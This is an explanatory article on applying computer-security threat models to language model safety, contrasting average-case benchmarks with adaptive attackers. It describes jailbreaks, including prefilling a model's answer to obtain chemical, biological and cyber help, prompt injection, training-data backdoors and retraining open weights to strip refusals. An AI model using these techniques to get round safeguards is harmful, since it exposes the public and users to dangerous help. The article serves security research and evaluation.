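# How adversary assumptions from computer security change what counts as a safe language model

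## Threat models and average-case safety tests

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, then training it further to answer questions helpfully and decline requests that could lead to serious harm, such as for help with a weapon. Before release, they usually test the model by sending it a few hundred or a few thousand requests and counting the bad answers.

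Computer security has a harsher standard than average-case testing. Designers of ciphers and login systems assume that an opponent has studied the design and will keep changing tactics until something works. A low failure count on a sample of requests is weak evidence of security under this assumption, because the opponent will look for the requests that cause failures. Researchers now apply both standards to language models, and a model can pass one while failing the other badly.

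*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. This catches accidental changes but not deliberate ones by Eve, who can compute a new checksum for her altered message. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that only someone with a secret key can compute. The checksum works well against noise, and no amount of testing on noisy lines would have exposed its weakness against Eve.

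### What a threat model contains

Security work starts with a *threat model*, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) group these items into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They treat the threat model as part of the defence, partly because claims about a defence can't be meaningfully tested without one. For example, if a developer claims that a model "resists misuse" but can decide afterwards which attacks count, no experiment can refute the claim. Counting every attack would make the claim false for any model, because an attacker who can change the model's weights can make it print anything.

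An experiment could test, for example, the claim that a person with an ordinary paid account, who knows which filters the company runs and can spend a month and $5,000, cannot get working instructions for a chemical weapon. Someone who stole the model and retrained it would not refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated limits can show that a defence has little practical use, but does not break the defence, because nobody claimed it would stop such attacks.

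In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). A *black-box* attacker can send inputs and read outputs but knows little or nothing else. Many realistic attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the model's general architecture but not its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes black-box services that return only text from those that return the probability of each possible next word. These probabilities help an attacker considerably because they can show whether a failed attempt came close.

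An attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack gets the forbidden result, is hard to interpret on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, argues that a backdoor that triggers one chosen action in a robot and a sticker that makes the robot clumsier present different risks, and should not be ranked by comparing their success rates. Success rates for chatbots are also hard to compare if one attacker had ten tries and the other had a million.

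### Kerckhoffs's principle and the adaptive attacker

The assumption that an attacker knows how a system works is older than computers. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and they wanted field ciphers that did not depend on bulky codebooks, which an enemy could capture. Kerckhoffs's second rule was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern wording, that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys and that the designer should treat everything else as public.

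The principle tells designers to assume that attackers know the design, though it doesn't require anyone to publish it. An army can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked method means replacing every device that uses it. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and allow a defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every query meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

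By those conditions, the hidden instructions that companies place before a chatbot's conversations are poor secrets. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, report that attackers had already widely extracted and leaked such instructions from custom chatbots.

An attacker who knows how a defence works will use that knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may construct a new attack against the changed version.

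Early work on image classifiers shows why the order of moves matters. Many automated attacks on these programs follow the gradient, a calculation of which tiny change to the picture would increase the program's error fastest. Some defences made that calculation useless, so standard attacks failed and the defences looked strong. But the pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way, for instance by querying the classifier and watching its answers. Carlini and colleagues conclude that testing against attacks that aren't adapted to the defence has very limited value, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum.

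### Security as a game

Cryptography formalized these habits. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes the usual definition of security, in which an adversary plays a game against a "challenger" who follows fixed rules. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can win noticeably more often than a target rate, such as the rate for blind guessing.

For encryption, the game in the textbook by Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, goes like this. The adversary picks two messages of equal length and hands both to the challenger. The challenger draws a random key, encrypts one of the two and hands back the result. The adversary studies it and outputs a guess, 0 or 1. The adversary's *advantage* is

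$$\text{Adv}(A) = \big|\Pr[A \text{ outputs } 1 \mid \text{message } 0] - \Pr[A \text{ outputs } 1 \mid \text{message } 1]\big|,$$

where each probability is conditional on which message the challenger encrypted. Someone who ignores the encrypted text has an advantage of 0, and someone who can always tell the messages apart has an advantage of 1. The cipher is *semantically secure* if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage. The adversary is very generously placed here, since it chose the messages itself and only has to tell which one came back.

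In this definition, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, which can be thought of as the key length. "Negligible" means smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in that parameter once the parameter is large enough. As an example, Boneh and Shoup imagine the best possible algorithm running on 10,000 computers for 10 years and ending with an advantage of $2^{-100}$, less than one in $10^{30}$. They also state that a negligible chance multiplied by any reasonable number of attempts is still negligible.

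Cryptographers assume that an attacker has limited computing power and must finish in a reasonable time, because security against an unlimited attacker requires impractically long keys. Claude Shannon proved that a cipher which leaks nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power needs a key at least as long as the message, so a one-gigabyte video would need a one-gigabyte key. The challenger's moves are fixed, but the adversary may use any method within the compute limit, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

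No test can cover every possible attack method, and Boneh and Shoup say that no number of unit tests will uncover a security flaw in a cryptosystem. Evidence of security therefore has to come from proof. A typical proof shows that anyone who could win the security game could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard, so the guarantee depends on that belief being correct.

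Language models have no guarantees comparable to those in cryptography. NIST notes that no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold whatever the attacker's computing power, exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. Safety claims can still take the same form as cryptographic ones, which specify a type of attacker and its budget and cover every attacker that fits the description. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, the defence may be inconvenient to attack, but its strength is unrelated to the computational hardness that protects a cipher.

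### How developers train and test behaviour

Most work on language model safety has instead pursued *behavioural alignment*, which means training and testing a model so that its observable answers and actions are helpful and harmless. The standard method has four steps, which NIST illustrates with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of internet text. The resulting base model has many abilities, including some its developer does not want it to have. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this use of human comparisons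 *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

Refusal training applies the same tools to forbidden requests. As Qi and colleagues describe, a company collects a large set of questions and instructions that the model should refuse, many of them written by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. It then fine-tunes the model until it is unlikely to comply. Mathematically, the company minimises average risk over a fixed distribution, which the collected examples represent.

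Safety tests, like safety training, rely on a sample of requests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of requests with a rule for scoring the answers. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports the share of harmful requests that it answered. A benchmark is still a sample when it includes prompts that once defeated an earlier model, as many do, although such prompts can make it look like a security test. Nasr and colleagues object to testing defences with these stored prompts, because each is an attack designed against another system, and a defence can block them all without being any harder to get around. They adapted their own attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

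Behavioural training still has value, because most people who use a chatbot are not trying to break it. Qi and colleagues insist that it reduces accidental harm and that one successful attack does not cancel that benefit. They object to what developers leave out. As a small piece of evidence, they note that a long 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on one family of models uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of the AI. Keyword counts are weak evidence of what developers think, but a gap that large is suggestive.

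### The two standards as formulas

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives a forbidden answer to the input $x$. An *average-case test* estimates

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,],$$

the expected failure rate when requests come from some distribution $D$, such as last month's traffic or the items of a benchmark. A *worst-case test* is after

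$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in \mathcal{A}}\; p(x),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of inputs that the attacker in the threat model can produce. $D$ describes what people usually send. $\mathcal{A}$ describes what one particular opponent could send, and it does not matter how rarely anyone else would send it.

Two models can both fail on average once in 10,000 requests but differ in their worst case. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any request. The second always fails on one request out of the 10,000 and never fails on the others. An average-case test over independently drawn requests gives them the same score. If the attacker can produce all of these requests, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is 0.0001 for the first model and 1 for the second, because the attacker only has to find the request that always fails and repeat it. Qi and colleagues make a similar point more generally, that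 a failure that would occur by accident once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time.

A maximum is also harder to estimate than an average. Carlini and colleagues observe that a tester can estimate an average by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand cases and computing the mean. This method doesn't work for a maximum. In their example, a system fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random ones has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure, and would probably conclude that the system never fails. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible too, so testers search for attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the defence fails, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the tester lacked imagination or money.

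Published attack success rates usually mix the two formulas. If $H$ is a list of harmful requests and $a(x)$ is the version of request $x$ that results from attack method $a$, then the natural quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}\,\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; p(a(x))\Big],$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ now a set of attack methods. The average runs over what the attacker might want, and for each want the attacker uses whatever works best. Carlini and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for images. The position of the maximum matters more than it may seem. Suppose one method always works on half of the requests and another always works on the other half. A tester who reports each method separately publishes two rates of 50%, while an attacker who can use both gets everything. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring the best attack on each item for this reason.

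### One failure in 10,000

A model that fails once in 10,000 tries is 99.99% safe by the average-case measure, and few benchmarks are large enough to notice that it fails at all. A test with 1,000 requests would show no failures about 90% of the time. Now give an attacker 10,000 independent tries, each with the same chance $p = 1/10{,}000$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^{k} = 1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

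If a model fails once in 10,000 tries on average, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success with 1,000 tries and about 95% with 30,000. Against a cipher with a failure chance of $2^{-100}$ per try, 10,000 tries would give the attacker a total chance of less than one in $10^{26}$. That chance is negligible in practice, while a failure rate of one in 10,000 is far too high to be. 10,000 tries is also not many for a machine. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated search that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, 256,000 in all, to build one short attack string.

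The calculation wrongly assumes that the tries are independent, which in some ways overstates the attacker's chance of success. The model with the fixed weak spot fails on one particular request, so an attacker who wants something else can repeat the same question 10,000 times and be refused every time. The company may also notice a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents and close the account.

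More often, assuming that tries are independent makes a model look safer than it is. An attacker's tries are independent only if the attacker learns nothing from them. A real attacker drops the approaches that get flat refusals and works on those that get partial answers, and a white-box attacker can compute which changes make the forbidden text more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every refusal doubled the attacker's chance of success on the next try. Starting from one in 10,000, the attacker would have a 62% chance of succeeding within 13 tries, about the same as with 10,000 independent tries. Real attackers do not improve that steadily, but a defender can still learn very little from a benchmark failure rate about how many tries an attacker will need.

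Rare failures matter even without an attacker, because popular models receive so many requests. At one failure in 10,000, a billion ordinary requests produce 100,000 failures. Nobody can build a test set of billions of queries before release, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a smaller set is to draw out the bad behaviour, then uses statistics of extreme values to forecast the worst cases at larger scale. The paper expresses the hope that for many risks past queries resemble future ones, but an attacker has good reason to send queries that don't. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers the models that robots and other agents use to predict their surroundings, argues that evidence that a system withstands random corruption cannot replace evidence that it withstands an adaptive opponent.

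### Where the attacker stands

The set $\mathcal{A}$ depends on what the attacker controls. NIST distinguishes four things that an attacker of a text-generating system might control: the queries, the outside material that the model reads, the training data and the model itself. Each type of control corresponds to a kind of attacker.

A user who can only type requests and read the answers has enough access to attempt two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, where safeguards include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. *Training-data extraction* is the recovery of text from the model's training set by querying or inspecting the model. Its victims are the people who wrote the text or appear in it, and the recovered text may include a phone number that the developer never knew was in the training set. Someone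 who holds the model's weights has more ways to attempt either attack.

In a *prompt injection* attack, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email, a web page or a document. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses the shorter term more broadly.) The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside document as one run of text, with no reliable mark of which parts it should obey. NIST compares this to a decades-old flaw in database software, in which a program mistakes a customer's input for a command. Nasr and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks by who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's wishes, usually to get content that could harm the public. Prompt injection harms the user, whose assistant may send private files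 to a stranger or delete them.

Attackers who supply training data act long before release. Developers collect text from so many websites that an attacker may be able to plant some of it. NIST describes how an attacker can buy web domains that a published dataset still points to and replace their contents. The planted material can create a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. A company that offers ready-made models for others to build on can also plant a backdoor. The attacker usually needs to plant the behaviour and later supply the trigger. The model behaves normally on ordinary requests, so $R_{\text{avg}}$ may be close to zero while $R_{\text{worst}}$, for an attacker who knows the trigger, is close to 1.

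Attackers who hold a model's weights can do the most. With a little further training, they can remove its tendency to refuse, so they don't need a clever prompt. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an *open-weight* model. For other models, only the developer's staff and anyone who steals the weights can do this. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service give them a more limited form of the same power.

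Developers who worry about that attacker may prefer that the model not have the dangerous knowledge at all. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove particular data or knowledge. It began largely as a privacy measure for people who want their records removed from a model. NIST divides the methods into exact ones, which retrain the model from the beginning or from an earlier saved version, and approximate ones, which adjust the existing weights and require far less computation. An average-case test of unlearning asks the altered model questions about the removed subject and counts the correct answers. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further before asking it the same questions.

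## How security researchers came to work on language model safety

Research on attacks against machine learning began largely with spam. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past a filter that had learned to weigh individual words, while leaving the message readable. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) count these emails as the first *adversarial examples* against such filters, meaning inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the text inside attached images. Filter makers added software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images in random noise to defeat it.

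Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct the many papers that dated the field to 2014, when image classifiers became its main subject. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had shown that a change people could hardly see could make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures, so an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

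Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, later explained this work to alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In his example, a network classifies a picture as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then as guacamole with 99% confidence after a change too small to see. Carlini grants that nobody wants to cause this particular error, but he finds the example worrying because the attack is so simple. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, while the attack adjusts the picture to increase that error.

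Researchers soon settled on a standard version of the problem. The attacker receives a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, and looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $L$ measures the network's error and $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. The limit $\epsilon$ is a rough substitute for "still looks the same to a person", and it gave everyone the same exact problem to work on.

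### Three rounds of broken defences

Many papers proposed defences, and a small group of researchers kept breaking them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested and defeated ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting and rejecting adversarial images. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about it, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images.

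One of the ten detection methods, by Grosse and colleagues, trained a network to put adversarial images in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an adversary who didn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly against the defended network and succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than an undefended network required.

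A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient calculation, and new attacks beat six of those completely and one partly. The other two relied on *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own network during training and teach it the right answers. Under attack, the better of these two had 47% accuracy on a set of small colour pictures, which was at least as high as its inventors had claimed. An ordinary network scores about 95% on the same pictures when nobody is attacking.

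By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether the defences had improved too. They chose thirteen from leading conferences and got around them all, using attacks that were simpler than the inventors' own and needed no new techniques. Many inventors had reused an attack that had beaten a different defence, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they did report on every defence they picked.

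Carlini says in his talk that researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. The best accuracy under attack on small colour pictures seemed to rise steadily at first, but then levelled off.

### The dispute over small changes

Some people inside the field doubted that this problem had much to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had also worked on the 2013 paper, looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make a change people couldn't see. They found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will tolerate the worse picture. A malware author can rewrite the whole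 program as long as it still does its damage.

The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier, works every time and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing ones anyway.

They also had a technical complaint, that the usual measures of how much a picture has changed match human sight poorly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most pictures these measures count it as a large change.

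This criticism undermines the defences more than the attacks. An attacker who can change anything can also make tiny changes, so a defence that fails against tiny changes will fail against this attacker too, while one that withstands them may still offer no protection in practice. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the size of changes, in which attackers had full access to each defence and could submit any picture whose content was unambiguous to people.

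### How the two groups met

Alignment researchers started from a different worry. Lin and colleagues trace the field name "AI safety" to discussions from the mid-2000s about how to keep a hypothetical superintelligent machine beneficial to humanity. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues turned to accidents in existing kinds of machine learning, and treated security as a separate but closely related field. The people who trained models on human preferences were also mostly concerned with accidents and bad instructions.

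Language model developers also attacked their own models. Ganguli and colleagues published early work in 2022 on *red teaming*, in which people write prompts to try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Companies then trained models to refuse such prompts, as Qi and colleagues describe. Adversarial training of image classifiers looks similar, but there the developer searches for new attacks as the network changes, whereas a fixed list of prompts does not adapt to the model.

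The two lines of work met in 2023, when Carlini and other researchers published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* and Zou and colleagues published an automated attack on models that had been through alignment training. In the attack, a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer with words of agreement. The program targets these opening words because nobody can write down a formula for "this answer explains how to build a bomb". In his talk, Carlini describes this approach as a hack that sometimes works. A failed search doesn't prove that no other wording would succeed.

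By October 2023, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* was warning that researchers testing language model defences were about to repeat the faulty evaluations of earlier work on image models. It also showed that someone with an open-weight model can directly alter the numbers into which the model converts words, and so trigger any affirmative response with little computation.

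### Credit, disclosure and access

Researchers can publish an attack that breaks someone else's defence, but usually not one that breaks their own. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, argues that an inventor who has spent six months on a defence therefore has no reason to attack it seriously. He also blames peer review, because each of the big conferences received between 50 and 100 defence papers and some inevitably went to reviewers who could not judge them. Reviewers also favoured papers that claimed to stop every kind of attacker, a claim Carlini thinks no correct paper can make. He would prefer modest defences against a narrower, realistic attacker.

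Security researchers largely dismiss a defence after one successful adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues think this can lead people to neglect easy measures that would prevent accidents even though a determined attacker could bypass them. Attack papers can also end up having little to do with real harm, much as the stop sign papers did. A 2025 workshop talk, *How (not) to hack AI?*, argues that jailbreak research has focused disproportionately on elaborate optimisation attacks, with little thought about whether the jailbreaks matter. The same research mostly ignores people who get past a model's refusals by persisting over a long conversation, although they are very common.

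The customs for reporting a failure come from computer security. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper and offered to share code. All but one group replied, and those who did agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code publicly. In a 2024 post, Carlini describes an exchange that went less well. He told a group of researchers that the defence in their conference paper had a bug. They changed it, he broke the new version, and they sent another fix, which he broke by changing one line of code.

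Openness is easier with a research prototype than with a product people use. Qi and colleagues draw a parallel with nuclear weapons, where the US often found it more feasible to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because those could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

Access has also become more restricted. Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code of every defence they studied, but many of the most influential language models are available to outsiders only through a company's online service. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that companies update these models silently, so researchers may not know which version they are testing.

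### What "safety" and "security" mean

Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from attackers. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. The two definitions usually agree. Under either one, a self-driving car that drives well but that a hacker can take over is safe but insecure, and a medical program that protects its records but gives biased advice is secure but unsafe.

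Jailbreaks are harder to classify as safety or security failures. Critics of jailbreak research say that a jailbroken model's instructions for a bomb are usually too simplistic to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues respond that the system is supposed to refuse, so defeating the refusal is a security failure whether or not the instructions work. Someone concerned only with safety would first want to know whether they work. Qi and colleagues want researchers to study these failures now, while the harm is moderate, because more capable models could do more damage.

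The distinction between safety and security also affects funding. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excludes research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run a programme on defending AI against deliberate deception. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security, and Qi and colleagues warn that negotiators could misunderstand what an agreement on "AI safety" covers.

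Aircraft and nuclear engineers have used the word "safety" for longer than either group. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the terms of safety engineering but giving them weaker meanings. In safety engineering, a society decides how much risk it will accept from a system in a particular use, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. The strictest level on one standard scale allows a safety function to fail in 0.001% to 0.01% of the cases where it has to act. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies instead promise that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a number or defining the terms.

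They also object to the companies' use of "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds. AI companies use the word to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. The companies learn little from this about how a whole system would hold up in a particular setting.

Requiring a stated limit would improve many safety claims, but the engineers' limits do not deal with attackers. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 ordinary requests would be at the edge of the strictest level, yet a persistent attacker could probably still make it fail.

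### The renamed institutes

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios reported the change in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, which also reported that the UK and the US had refused to sign a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that growth policies should take priority over AI safety regulation.

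The experts who spoke to Axios agreed that security means protecting models from threats such as hacking, data theft and poisoned training data. They did not agree on what safety means, and warned that a narrow definition might leave out ethical problems such as biased decisions. Dane Sherrets, of the security company HackerOne, said that some of the UK's safety work, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material, seemed to be continuing. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against drawing rigid lines between the two fields, but said that everything done so far had been largely ineffective.

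In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed "safety" from the name without adding "security".

### The case that the field is not progressing

Rando and colleagues presented their position paper in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic, and Zhang and Tramèr work at ETH Zurich. Carlini and Tramèr had spent years breaking defences for image models, so they knew the earlier failures first-hand.

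They start with the image problem, which is still largely unsolved after a decade even though the attacker's goal, the permitted changes and the score are all precisely defined. They then argue that language models have made research harder in three ways.

Security problems are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers can check whether a classifier mislabelled a picture, but whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers also had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because replacing a cat with a dog proves nothing. Language models have no such natural limit. A model should never explain how to build a bomb, however someone asks, so any input could be an attack, and many studies let the attacker retrain the model as well. Some inputs still prove nothing, such as a request to repeat harmful text that the user supplies.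 It is also hard to define what counts as training data for a particular text. A model may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having been trained on the book.

They are also harder to solve. An attacker can use the gradient to change every pixel of a picture slightly. Text is made of discrete pieces that can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Rando and colleagues describe automated searches over text as close to random search. They cite research from 2024 in which people found better attacks by hand than programs did. The lack of strong automated attacks also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs a supply of them. The mathematical guarantees for images relied on limits to what the attacker could change, and nobody has found a similar limit for text.

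Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. No formula can determine whether an answer is harmful, so researchers usually have a second language model judge the answers. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Attackers can fool the judge, and a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful answers. A model that refuses everything would also look perfectly safe, and no single test measures how much less useful a defence makes a model. In the discussion after his talk, Carlini acknowledged that text might be easier to defend than images because there are fewer possible inputs. But he said he can find out in two days whether an image defence works, and he doesn't think anyone in the world can do this for a language model.

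Rando and colleagues look for these difficulties in six research areas. They find all of them in work on poisoned training data and the fewest in work on membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. Prompt injection fits the argument less well than they suggest. They list it among the areas where success is hard to define, but also acknowledge that a tester can directly check whether a hijacked assistant sent an email. Building a realistic test environment and finding the strongest attack are harder.

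Rando and colleagues also answer four objections, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved on to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues asked them to in 2018. Rando and colleagues see value in exposing real vulnerabilities, even when harm is vaguely defined. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend small, exact problems, because they see little hope of solving the vague ones if researchers cannot solve the exact ones.

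Other researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. They argue that an image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can break a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. They also compare defences that look for warning signs inside the model to the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated.

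Many companies now combine several imperfect defences and keep some details secret, hoping to make a successful attack unlikely. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they worry that complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing the system properly, which has led to serious breaches in older branches of security.

The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to jailbreak than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true and that average-case safety may be improving, but they say worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

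The title of Rando and colleagues' paper claims more than their argument supports. If nobody can measure defences reliably, nobody can show that they have stopped improving, and in the text they say only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. The problems with evaluation may also be easier to fix than they suggest. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) finds faults at every stage, from choosing test questions to judging answers, but treats them as noise and bias that better guidelines can reduce. Experts can still expose weak defences, as Nasr and colleagues did in 2025, but confirming that a defence is strong is much harder.

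## Jailbreak tests with fixed prompts and with adaptive attackers

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026, usually refuses direct requests for harmful help, but an attacker who writes the start of its answer can get it to comply. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and reported the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. They first asked it directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied with 0.3% of the requests. Then they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, and let the model continue. It gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the method worked in every area they tested.

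A developer who ran only the fixed-prompt test could truthfully report that the model refuses 997 of 1,000 harmful requests. But an attacker needs only the one text from the adaptive test, and using it takes no skill once someone has shared it.

The attack works because a model chooses each word to fit everything before it, including its own answer so far, so an answer that begins by agreeing usually continues to agree. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the position of the inserted text affects the attack, using passages that imitate the start of a model's reasoning about a harmful request. Placing these passages at the end of the user's message raised attack success rates by only 3 to 5 percentage points on recent models, compared with 35 to 41 points when they were placed at the start of the model's answer. For one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct,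 the success rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answers. Li and colleagues found that several companies also offered this feature in their online services, because it has legitimate uses such as making a model answer in a fixed format.

FAR.AI had found a similar gap six months earlier in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine report that the model blocked every direct request, but that three attacks each succeeded at least 99.6% of the time overall. The easiest attack took about 15 minutes and used a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged on the new one.

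That attack was not adaptive, so a fixed test that included it would have exposed the problem. Some of the difference between the two verdicts therefore comes from testers leaving well-known attacks out of their prompt sets, which they could easily fix, and the rest comes from attackers inventing new ones.

### How a fixed benchmark works

A fixed benchmark has a set of prompts, a judge that classifies the answers and a formula that turns the judge's decisions into a score. Most researchers borrow their prompts from existing sets. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five such sets, covering risks including violence, fraud and harassment, and ran them on 24 models. They wanted a common standard because developers were choosing their own tests. According to a count they cite, developers and researchers had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since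 2018 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024.

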